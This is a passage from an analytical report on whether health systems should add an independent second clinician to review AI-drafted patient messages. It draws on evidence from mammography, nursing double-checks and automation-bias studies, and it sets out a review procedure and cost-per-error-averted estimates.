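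The best argument for adding a second reviewer is that the first seems to miss so many errors. The 20 doctors in the portal experiment had high miss rates, and Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that cancer specialists found an average of only 47.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries. A reader who misses about half the errors leaves far more for a colleague to find than a screener who misses one relevant abstract in eight.

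Errors in drafts may also be much more common than cancers on mammograms. Suppose again that 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors and the first reviewer leaves 30 uncorrected. A second reviewer who corrects a third of those would fix 10 errors per 1,000 drafts. In the mammogram studies, a second reader found roughly 0.4 to 0.8 additional cancers per 1,000 women. But most errors in drafts are far less serious than a missed cancer. If only one draft in 1,000 had a dangerous error and the reviewers corrected those at the same rates, the second reviewer would stop about one dangerous error in every 5,000 drafts.

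The main reason to expect a smaller gain with AI drafts is that both reviewers would see the model's answer in the same draft before forming their own. People who screen abstracts, read mammograms or independently extract data start from the original material, with no suggested answer.

When a clinician reviews an AI-drafted message, the language model has the role of the person who fills in the form in the extraction trials, and the clinician has the role of the verifier. A second reviewer would be a second verifier, which none of those trials tested. The trials found only small differences between verification and independent extraction, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that one person can check a completed form almost as well as two people can fill it in separately. But the verifiers could check the form against the paper, which was supposed to contain everything on the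 form. A patient's message may not contain everything the reply needs to address, as in the nausea case, where the message did not include the question about pregnancy.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is about AI as a second reader for a clinician's diagnosis, also warns that a second reader must not fail on the same cases as the first. Some overlap is tolerable, though, since the film mammogram studies found a useful gain even when two readers together missed 17% of the cancers. That is almost three times the 6% expected under the product rule if each reader misses 25%. Some of the extra misses could also have come from arbitrators who overruled a correct reader.

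In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems, with no human reviewers, check the papers independently. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so the systems evidently noticed different errors in the same polished text. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. The experiment did not measure false alarms, and it pooled more than two systems, so the rise from 71 to 93 is not an estimate for a pair of clinicians. The results do suggest that adding readers may help less with missing information than with wrong statements.

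Mammogram readers are also more likely than message reviewers to learn of their errors. Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the mammogram studies followed women for 12 months or more to count interval cancers. A screening programme can therefore estimate how many cancers its readers missed, and the readers can learn from them. An error in a patient message may never be discovered, because the patient may recover anyway, ignore the advice or go to another hospital. A health system that adds a second reviewer would then see the cost every day but have little evidence of the benefit. Regular tests with planted errors could provide some of the missing feedback.

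Reviewers' training could either increase or reduce the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Clinicians who answer portal messages know a lot of medicine, but checking AI drafts is new to many of them. The results from mammography and abstract screening suggest that less practised readers gain more from a second opinion because they miss more. The evidence from data extraction is less clear. Mathes and colleagues describe a study in which error rates were between 24% and 26% whether people had minimal, moderate or substantial extraction experience. But Zhu and colleagues found wrong entries in 28.9% of the work of students who had done a meta-analysis and 39.1% of the work of those who had not. If experience does matter, a novice would leave many errors for a second reviewer to find, but a second novice would not be especially good at finding them.

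As a first estimate, a health system could reasonably assume that a second reviewer will remove about a third of the errors the first one leaves. The true share will depend on the kind of error. The four-fifths figure from abstract screening looks too optimistic for AI drafts. If a local test produces a figure that high, the team should check whether its planted errors were too easy to spot.

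## Keeping the second review independent

The estimate that a second reviewer removes about a third of the remaining errors assumes that the two people check independently. Hospitals have tried for decades to get independent checks of medicines by requiring two nurses to check a dose before a patient receives it. Checking a dose is different from reading a draft, but both are repetitive, often hurried and done by people with other work waiting.

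### Double-checks on hospital wards

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises a study that Westbrook's team published in 2021. Seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors.

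The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines. It gave nurses step-by-step instructions and told them not to share details of the medicine before or during the check. The rule covered 3,563 of the doses, and 36 (1.0%) had an independent check. Another 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information such as the drug's name. The remaining 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

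| | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check mandatory | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double-check, after adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. For the mandatory checks, the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. There were so few independent checks that the team analysed them together with the primed ones. The result therefore applies to primed checks and does not show whether independent ones work.

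Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which a second check was optional, and errors were less common among those 416. Only seven of these checks were independent, so primed checks seem to have helped here. But the result may reflect which doses the nurses chose to check. They asked for a second check more often when they were not multitasking and after 6 p.m. The analysis adjusted for both, but not for related factors such as how rushed a nurse felt. A nurse with time to fetch a colleague also has time to measure the dose carefully, and might have made fewer errors even without the check.

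Selection could also have hidden some of the benefit. Less experienced nurses asked for optional checks more often, perhaps because they were unsure about a dose. If so, the doses they chose to have checked were riskier than average, and the odds ratio understates the benefit of checking. A nurse with a specific doubt can also point it out to a colleague, which a blanket rule does not achieve.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for someone to do it. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a US study by Konwinski and colleagues covered 37,968 high-risk doses in a children's intensive care unit over 40 months. A double-check took 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check, and double-checking did not lower the rate of medication events or deaths, or shorten stays. However,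 the study counted only medication events that staff reported, so it would have missed errors they didn't notice.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of these three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Across all the studies, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses they were supposed to. Only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

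The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, responded to this review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP agrees that good studies are scarce but still supports independent double-checks, provided that hospitals use them judiciously.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that the main obstacles to double-checking were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Some junior nurses also hesitated to question a senior colleague. Education did not always help. After one Malaysian neonatal unit gave its nurses lectures, posters, feedback and a standard procedure, the share of doses with a second check of the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The nurses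 could not find a free colleague or did not want to interrupt one.

### When researchers enforce independence

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, in which nurses did have to check independently. In two-hour simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair used both checking systems in random order. The table shows the share of planted errors they found.

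| | Single check | Independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Nurses with at least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Overall, adding a second nurse cut the share of missed errors from 33.7% to 22.3%. This reduction of about a third matches the estimate for AI drafts, though the task was different. If the nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have missed only about 11%. Less experienced nurses did slightly worse in pairs than alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

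*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation, suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of error. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, nurses found a wrong vial 54% of the time with a single check and 100% with a double-check. For a wrong dose, the rates were 9% and 33%, so most pairs still missed it. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly offered reassurance, which could not have happened if both had written down their findings before talking.

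Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes checking from critical thinking. A check compares information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription, whereas spotting a mistake in the prescription itself takes critical thinking. The wrong dose was a mistake in the prescription itself. A reviewer can check a dose in an AI draft against the medication list, but the pregnancy question in the nausea case took critical thinking.

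In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people check in pairs for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated, and people did better on matching tasks than on tasks that required critical analysis. This is the most direct evidence that independence itself matters, although the participants were not checking clinical text.

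### Two people with one automated aid

Reviewers of AI drafts check a machine's work, unlike nurses who double-check a colleague's syringe. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person helps when people rely on an automated aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, has the details.

The 144 student participants flew a simulated aircraft, either alone (48 people) or in two-person crews (48 crews). They had to follow a moving target, respond to points on a map and watch several gauges. An automated aid told them when to act, but six times it gave no alert when they needed to respond, and another six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught all 12 failures by checking the map and gauges.

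On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events without an alert and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. If crew members had made errors at those rates but monitored fully independently, crews would have averaged about 0.6 missed events and 1.8 wrong instructions followed. Missing an event because the aid gave no alert resembles overlooking an omission in an AI draft, and following a wrong instruction resembles leaving a wrong statement in the draft.

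Students whose training described automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction was less effective, and adding the word "Verify" to the display had no effect. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

However, the crews were not doing independent double reviews, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and the two never recorded separate answers. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a busy colleague who glances at a reviewer's screen than about two people who each read the draft properly.

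There is little evidence for a second checker in other industries either. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies of aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Someone who knows that a colleague will check the same work may feel less responsible for the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and they call the resulting drop in effort social loafing.

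*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who shared the job with a partner, in two experiments. Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found fewer cross-checks when people shared the task.

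The nurses in Westbrook's trial showed the same tendency. The less experienced ones found 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. If they found 73% of the errors alone, they found only about 58% as first checker, so the second nurse had to find about another 15% for the pair to match one nurse checking alone.

A similar drop could remove much of the benefit of reviewing AI drafts twice. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40% of errors. Two such reviewers who miss errors independently would find 64% between them. If each finds a quarter fewer because the other is there, each finds 30% and the pair finds 51%. Adding the second reviewer then raises the share of errors found by 11 percentage points instead of 24, and the gain would be smaller still if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

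Social loafing is not inevitable. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals. The experienced nurses in Westbrook's trial benefited considerably from a second checker. Mammogram readers normally know that a colleague will read the same images, yet screening programmes still find more cancers with two readers than with one.

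It is less clear that managers can make people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked automated systems more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect. The association may arise because naturally careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

Diffusion of responsibility also can't explain every error on the wards. A nurse who reads out the dose while a colleague checks the syringe primes the colleague to see that dose, however hard both of them try.

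### A procedure for AI drafts

Nobody seems to have tested a procedure for reviewing AI drafts independently, so the one described here is based on results from other tasks. It has one practical advantage over checking medicines, which is that two people can read a draft at different times and in different places, so the first reviewer does not have to interrupt a colleague.

The software first saves the model's unedited draft. Both reviewers open that version, without each other's corrections, along with the patient's message and full record, including any notes or test results the model did not have.

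Before opening the draft, each reviewer reads the patient's message and notes what a good reply should cover. This takes a little time, but without it both reviewers start from the model's answer and may overlook the same omission. For a long discharge summary, reviewers would probably have to settle for a short list of essentials, such as medicine changes and follow-up tests.

Each reviewer then notes every problem they find, with the passage in the draft and the evidence in the patient's record. A reviewer who finds no problems has to say so. The software hides both sets of findings until both reviewers have submitted them, and keeps the original entries after that. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for medicines, in which each nurse enters a calculation separately and the system flags any discrepancy.

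The two reviewers should come from different professions or start with different tasks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) had 86 pairs of hospital staff prepare an opioid for a fictitious patient in a room with hidden errors. Pairs of doctors noticed a documented allergy 75% of the time, compared with 47% for pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants. The nurses and assistants noticed an expired drug more often than the doctors did (69% to 46%). The study did not test mixed pairs, and only 24 of the pairs were doctors, but the results suggest that a doctor and a nurse would be less likely to miss the same errors than two doctors would.

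For a portal reply, a nurse or pharmacist could begin by comparing every name, dose and date with the record, while a doctor begins by looking for anything the patient might need that the draft leaves out. Both should still read the whole draft. If one checks only the doses and the other only the advice, only one person reviews each part. Specific prompts can also help. ECRI cites a simulation in which second nurses detected 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

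Both reviewers need scheduled time for this work, free of phone calls and clinic appointments. The Malaysian unit shows what can happen when a rule requires a second person but nobody frees one from other duties. Reviewers should also learn about automation bias before they start and receive private feedback on which planted errors they missed. If only some messages get a second review, the first reviewer should not know in advance which ones.

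### Who arbitrates and who signs

Suppose a patient asks for a refill of a blood pressure drug and mentions chest tightness. The table shows what two reviewers might record about the AI draft.

| Point in the draft | Nurse's finding | Doctor's finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose given as 10 mg | The record lists 5 mg | The record lists 5 mg | The signing clinician corrects it |
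| Nothing about chest tightness | None | The reply needs to address it urgently | A clinician contacts the patient immediately |
| "As we discussed in May" | The notes mention no such discussion | None | The arbitrator checks the notes from May |

The arbitrator should be a third clinician who knows the subject and has not worked on the draft. A pharmacist could settle most disputes about doses, and a senior doctor could settle those about diagnosis or urgency. The arbitrator sees the two findings and the evidence but not the reviewers' names, so that the reviewers' rank does not sway the decision. A possible emergency should never wait for arbitration. A small clinic without a third person could correct anything that either reviewer flags, as long as the record supports the correction.

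One clinician, normally the one responsible for the patient's care, should sign the message after reading the final version, because two equal signatures could encourage each signer to rely on the other. The log should still name the second reviewer and the arbitrator, and the signing clinician should have to give a reason for rejecting a correction that the arbitrator upheld. If the signing clinician adds medical content at this stage, the second reviewer needs to read it, because nobody else has checked it.

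### Signs that independence has failed

Compliance figures alone are weak evidence that double-checks are independent or catch errors. Zhao and colleagues describe a Chinese hospital that reported 100% compliance with independent double-checks, based on inspections and nursing records, but warn that a documented check may not have been independent. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors present when the nurses did their double-check reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

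Timing is a better clue. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes nearly 40 seconds to read, not counting time spent on the patient's record. If many second reviews last less than ten seconds, the reviewers are probably clicking through. Long reviews prove less, because a draft can sit open during a phone call, so the log should also show whether the reviewer opened the record.

Another warning sign is that the reviewers almost never disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, they flagged 30 errors in total, but only 8 were flagged by both. Better drafts would lead to fewer disagreements, but also to fewer errors flagged by both reviewers. If the total stays at 30 and 28 are now flagged by both, the reviewers are probably sharing their findings.

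The log may also show that only the first reviewer changes anything. If two reviewers are equally good, each should account for about half of the errors that only one of them finds. The chance that the first reviewer would find all ten of ten such errors is about 1 in 1,000. A large difference in skill could produce the same pattern, so the team should compare how the two perform when each reviews alone.

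Finally, the team can repeat the test with planted errors in the training copy of the record system, this time with reviewers following the full procedure. If single reviewers miss 60% of the errors, as in the earlier invented results, and real pairs miss 58%, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The most informative errors are those that most people catch alone but both members of a pair miss, because an error that everyone misses may just be too hard to find.

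Logs cannot show whether two reviewers discussed a draft before submitting separate findings, because the times will look plausible and both entries will be complete. Westbrook's team discovered how rare independent checks were by using observers on the wards. A health system should occasionally observe its reviewers too. If they are sharing answers, it should find out whether they have enough time before sending them for more training.

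## Counting the cost of double review

Most of the cost of independent double review is staff time, but patients bear some of it too.

| Cost | What drives it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer's time | Number of drafts and minutes per draft | The health system, or staff who do the work unpaid in the evening |
| Arbitration | How often reviewers disagree | Senior clinicians, and the health system that pays them |
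| False alarms | How much correct text reviewers flag | Whoever has to check the record |
| Delayed replies | How long a draft waits for its second reader | The patient who wrote |
| Displaced care | Hours taken from appointments | Other patients |
| Software and training | Mostly fixed, whatever the number of drafts | The health system |

### What the first review already costs

The best timings of single review come from a Dutch academic hospital. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) used the record system's logs to time 100 clinicians as they answered 919 messages over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The table shows median times, so the two stages do not add up to the total.

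| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From a draft, keeping a substantial part | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| From a draft, discarding nearly all of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but they took 19 seconds longer to start. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance.

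The 157 seconds is not a clean measure of how long a reply takes without AI. The clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft, and may have chosen the ones with good drafts. They also saw the draft before deciding, so the figure may include some time reading drafts they then rejected.

At the median of 153 seconds each, 10,000 replies a month take 425 hours, or $51,000 if a clinician's time costs $120 an hour. The true total is probably higher, because a median gives little weight to the slowest replies. The 153 seconds also include reading the patient's message and writing the answer, which the logs don't separate from checking the draft.

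Other studies have found mixed results. Hu and colleagues describe one by Tai-Seale and colleagues that covered 10,679 primary care replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer replies. Drafts can also contain a lot of text that the doctor does not use. Tai-Seale and colleagues' paper, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, gives an example of a 103-word draft and the doctor's 59-word reply.

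NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a better result from the New York study, where drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, although the effort of reviewing them may offset the gain.

In tests on small sets of messages, Dartmouth's *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. An automated judge made the comparisons, so nobody edited the drafts in live use. Burdick thinks that models adapted in this way could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but the team has not yet timed anyone. He also told Dartmouth that a draft that needs 75% of its text changed may take longer than writing from scratch.

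Some of the benefit may not be time saved. Guo and colleagues found inconsistent time savings in real pilots, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Stanford researchers reached a similar view after 11 hospital doctors tried AI-drafted discharge summaries for ten weeks. According to epocrates, they warned that the relief could disappear if managers used it to justify seeing more patients. It could presumably also disappear if the same doctors had to review their colleagues' drafts.

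### Whether a second review uses up the saving

A one-minute second review takes more time than AI drafting saved in any study that measured the saving in seconds. The third row comes from *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covered visits by 68 patients to an orthopaedic office. On average, writing a note took 81 seconds and editing an AI note took 55.

| Text | Saved by the AI draft | Net result after a one-minute second review |
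|---|---|---|
| Portal replies, Dutch hospital | 4 s, possibly chance | 56 s lost |
| Portal replies, New York | About 20 s | 40 s lost |
| Orthopaedic visit notes | 26 s | 34 s lost |

Even the 25% saving that Burdick's colleagues estimate for shorter messages would be only 39 seconds of the Dutch 157.

A health system may still be willing to pay for a second review to improve safety, but it could also have clinicians write some replies themselves. At the Dutch medians, a draft with two reviewers takes 213 seconds of staff time, while writing a reply from scratch takes 157. If a single review of AI drafts is not safe enough for some kind of message, writing those replies from scratch may cost less than adding a reviewer. Clinicians make mistakes in their own replies too, so the health system would need to measure those errors by the same standard before choosing.

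### Delays and evening work

The patient's wait depends more on when the second review starts than on how long it takes. If the second reviewer opens the queue only at noon and at five, a reply ready at one o'clock waits four hours for a one-minute check.

The largest study of reply times shows that adding a step can slow a service. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, summarises an analysis of 983,154 first responses by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. After the centre introduced AI drafts in December 2024, turnaround time rose by 8.6% overall, but fell by 29.5% when clinicians used a draft.

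Unused drafts may slow people down, which would explain both results. Alternatively, clinicians may use drafts mainly for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, or something else may have changed at the hospital around the same time. Turnaround also normally includes the hours when a message sits unread, so a faster turnaround does not mean less work.

The drafts did not significantly change the overall share of replies that clinicians sent after hours, but the effect varied by type of message. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft lowered the share of after-hours replies by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it raised the share by 4.52 points, perhaps because a draft makes it easier to answer from home. If a doctor approves a draft at nine in the evening, either a second reviewer has to be on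 an evening rota or the patient waits until morning and loses the benefit of the faster reply.

The timing of the second review also involves a tradeoff between speed and cost. In New York, the model produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. If second reviewers start as soon as a draft appears, the two reviews can run in parallel, but most of the second reviewers' work is wasted. A service in which clinicians use one draft in five would pay for 50,000 second reviews to send 10,000 replies. Starting the second review only after a clinician decides to use the draft avoids that waste but makes the patient wait longer.

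### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Clinicians choose to use 10,000 AI drafts a month, and 5% of these, or 500, contain an error that could harm the patient. The first reviewer misses two thirds of the errors, or 333. A second reviewer spends one minute on each draft, at $120 an hour.

The second review takes 167 hours and costs $20,000 a month. If nobody hires extra staff, those hours equal 500 twenty-minute appointments.

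If the second reviewer also misses two thirds of errors, independently of the first, they catch a third of the 333 errors the first reviewer missed, or 111, at a cost of $180 per error averted. Under high dependence, as the nuclear handbook defines it, they catch only a sixth, or 56, at $360 per error averted.

In general,

cost per error averted = cost of one second review ÷ (*e* × *m* × *r*)

where *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *m* is the first reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the share of those missed errors that the second reviewer corrects. In the independent case, this is $2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.667 × 0.333), or $180.

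If only 0.5% of drafts contain an error, the second reviewer still reads all 10,000 but catches 11 errors instead of 111. The cost per error caught rises tenfold, to $1,800 if the reviewers are independent and $3,600 under high dependence.

One minute may be too short. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that reading 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. An independent reviewer also has to read the patient's message, look things up in the record and write down any findings. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, cites simulations in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. In the Sydney study, a nurse's second check of a medicine took 6.4 minutes.

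In the next table, the lower cost in each range is for independent reviewers and the higher one is for high dependence.

| Time per second review | Staff hours a month | Monthly cost | Cost per error averted, 5% of drafts faulty | Cost per error averted, 0.5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 83 | $10,000 | $90 to $180 | $900 to $1,800 |
| 1 minute | 167 | $20,000 | $180 to $360 | $1,800 to $3,600 |
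| 3 minutes | 500 | $60,000 | $540 to $1,080 | $5,400 to $10,800 |
| 4.5 minutes | 750 | $90,000 | $810 to $1,620 | $8,100 to $16,200 |

The table assumes that a quick reviewer catches as many errors as a slow one, which is unlikely. If halving the review time also halves the errors caught, the cost per error caught stays the same and more errors reach patients. Software could shorten the review without that drawback. The Stanford tool linked each statement in a summary to the note it came from, which should make wrong statements quicker to find. The links would not help a reviewer notice omissions.

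The average review time will also depend on the mix of messages. Clinical interpretation took extra time in the study Cheng En Xi summarised, so a service that handles mostly test results should expect longer reviews.

The hourly rate matters just as much. A second reviewer who costs $60 an hour halves every dollar amount in the table, if they catch as many errors. But the first reviewer may already be the cheaper one. TechTarget reports that in the New York study, drafts let clinics pass more messages to support staff. Having a doctor review those replies too would undo much of that saving.

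### Adding arbitration, false alarms and fixed costs

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each reviewer raises 10 false alarms per 1,000 drafts, two of which the other reviewer also raises. Over 10,000 drafts, the reviewers then disagree about 160 false alarms and, if they are independent, 222 real errors. An arbitrator who spends three minutes on each of these 382 disputes, at the same hourly rate, adds about $2,300 a month. The cost per error averted rises from $180 to about $200.

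An arbitrator's mistakes cost more than the arbitrator's time. In the earlier example, the arbitrator upheld 18 of 22 disputed errors. At that rate, double review loses some corrections that the first reviewer would have made alone, and its net gain falls from 111 corrected errors to 71. Each additional corrected error then costs about $315, or about $610 under high dependence.

These figures also assume that reviewers flag only errors, but clinicians differ a great deal in how they would answer the same message. The Dartmouth team had three clinicians each answer the same 40 messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Starting from that reply would have reduced the second clinician's edits by only 24%, about as much as the best AI drafts. Some clinicians, for example, thought that advice on what to do if symptoms got worse was not worth the extra burden on the patient.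 A colleague might flag the missing advice as an omission.

Reviewers often edit for length rather than accuracy. *Editing with AI* (2025) sorted 84 corrections that ophthalmologists made to AI answers, placing some in more than one category. The most common type, with 63 corrections, deleted redundant detail, while 27 addressed wrong or ambiguous content. If second reviewers also flag wordiness and 20% of drafts go to arbitration, the arbitrator's bill rises to $12,000 a month. Clear rules on what counts as an error therefore save money as well as making the scores more reliable.

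Software and training add proportionally more to the costs of small services. Suppose a health system spends $60,000 to build the two-reviewer screens and train staff. Spread over two years, that is $2,500 a month, a modest addition to $20,000 of reviewing time. A clinic with 1,000 drafts a month would spend only $2,000 on reviewing, so the same fixed costs would more than double its bill. The local test with planted errors described earlier would add about $4,000 for 33 hours of reading.

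### What an extra cancer costs in mammography

The Spanish breast screening study of 28,636 women used a decision model to compare the costs and results of double and single reading. The average cost per cancer detected was €8,287 with one reader and €8,912 with two, but each of the 11 additional cancers found with two readers cost €16,684. The two-reader average is lower because it spreads the cost of the second reader over all 148 cancers, most of which one reader would have found anyway.

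The researchers concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective for digital mammograms. Their estimate is uncertain because the difference of 11 cancers was not statistically significant. If the true difference were half as large, each extra cancer found would cost twice as much.

The $180 per error in the worked example is not directly comparable to the €16,684 for mammography because the outcomes are very different. The second reviewer catches about 11 errors per 1,000 drafts, most of which would probably do no harm, while the second mammogram reader found about 0.4 additional cancers per 1,000 women. If the health system counts only dangerous errors and finds one per 1,000 drafts, each one averted costs $9,000 with independent reviewers and $18,000 under high dependence, which is roughly in the same range as mammography.

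### From errors averted to harm averted

Many errors that reach a patient cause no harm. The patient may notice the mistake, a pharmacist may query the dose, or the symptom may go away by itself. The cost per harm averted is therefore the cost per error averted divided by the chance that an uncorrected error causes harm. The table uses a one-minute review and a 5% error rate, and excludes the cost of arbitration.

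| Chance that an uncorrected error causes harm | Harms averted a month | Cost per harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 to 11 | $1,800 to $3,600 |
| 1% | 0.56 to 1.1 | $18,000 to $36,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.056 to 0.11 | $180,000 to $360,000 |

Delays from the second review could cancel out its benefit. At a 1% chance of harm, independent reviewers avert about one harm a month. If waiting harmed one of the 10,000 patients, for example because nobody noticed that the message was urgent, the net benefit would be close to zero.

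The second review breaks even when the harm it averts is worth as much as the review costs:

chance of harm × cost of a harm = cost per error averted

A second independent reviewer is therefore justified only if uncorrected errors do an average of at least $180 of damage each, or $360 under high dependence, when the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that 1,000 uncorrected errors lead to 100 additional phone calls or visits at $150 each and five hospital stays at $20,000 each. The total is $115,000, or $115 per error, which is too little to justify either kind of second reviewer. With ten hospital stays, the damage is $215 per error, which would justify an independent reviewer but not a highly dependent one.

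By the same equation, if each error causes $115 of damage, an independent second review would be worth paying for only if it took 38 seconds or less.

Hospital bills are only part of the cost of an uncorrected error. If one such error in 100,000 caused a death, and the health system valued preventing a death at $10 million, that would add $100 per error and nearly double the $115. Whether double review is worth its cost can therefore depend on deaths so rare that a single health system might not see one in years.

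Whether a second review is worthwhile also depends on whose costs count. The health system pays the second reviewer, but if a missed error makes a patient ill, the patient suffers and an insurer may pay for the hospital stay. A second review can therefore lose money for the health system and still be worthwhile overall. It can also save the health system money without being worthwhile overall, if the reviewing hours come from appointments that other patients needed.

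### Inputs that nobody has measured

Anyone doing an economic evaluation has to assume how much the second reviewer adds, because there is no direct comparison of one reviewer with two. Several other inputs also lack direct measurements.

| Input | Value in the example | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an independent second review | 1 minute | 45 seconds to read a scribe note, 4.5 minutes to edit one |
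| Share of missed errors that the second reviewer corrects | 17% to 33% | About a third in several other checking tasks |
| Share of drafts in use with a potentially harmful error | 5% | 5.3% of scribe drafts at Davis had a potentially serious error |
| False alarms | 10 per 1,000 drafts for each reviewer | None for AI drafts |
| Arbitration | 3 minutes, with 18 of 22 errors upheld | None for AI drafts |
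| Chance that an uncorrected error causes harm | 0.1% to 10% | None |
| Harm caused by waiting for a second review | One patient in 10,000 | None |

A health system can measure the first five itself. The software can log the time per review and the number of disputes, the test with planted errors can show what pairs catch, and experts can look for errors in a sample of the drafts that clinicians chose to use.

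The chance of harm is the most important unknown, because plausible values differ by a factor of 100. It is also the hardest to measure. A team would need to find errors in messages that clinicians already sent, warn any patient who might still be at risk, and find out what happened to the others. Those warnings would prevent some of the harm the team was counting, so the measured rate would be too low.

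A manager can compare a second reviewer with another way of catching the same errors without that number, using only the cost per error averted, as long as both methods catch equally serious errors. If a list of approved abbreviations removed 50 errors a month for $1,000, it would cost $20 per error averted, and the health system should introduce the list before paying $180 per error for a second reviewer. The team would then have to recalculate the $180, because the list would leave fewer errors for the second reviewer to find.

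## Choosing where to use a second reviewer, human or machine

A health system can have a second reviewer check every draft, only the riskier ones, or none. It can also use software to look for errors the clinician missed, or audit a sample of messages after sending them. To choose sensibly, it first has to decide how many errors of each severity it will accept.

### Setting a threshold for "safe enough"

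Messages written with AI drafts should do no more harm than messages the same clinicians write unaided. This is a fairer threshold than zero errors, which clinicians' own writing would also fail. When Fox and colleagues checked notes against transcripts, they counted 345 critical discrepancies in the 53 clinician-written notes from one collection, or more than six per note, though their standard was strict.

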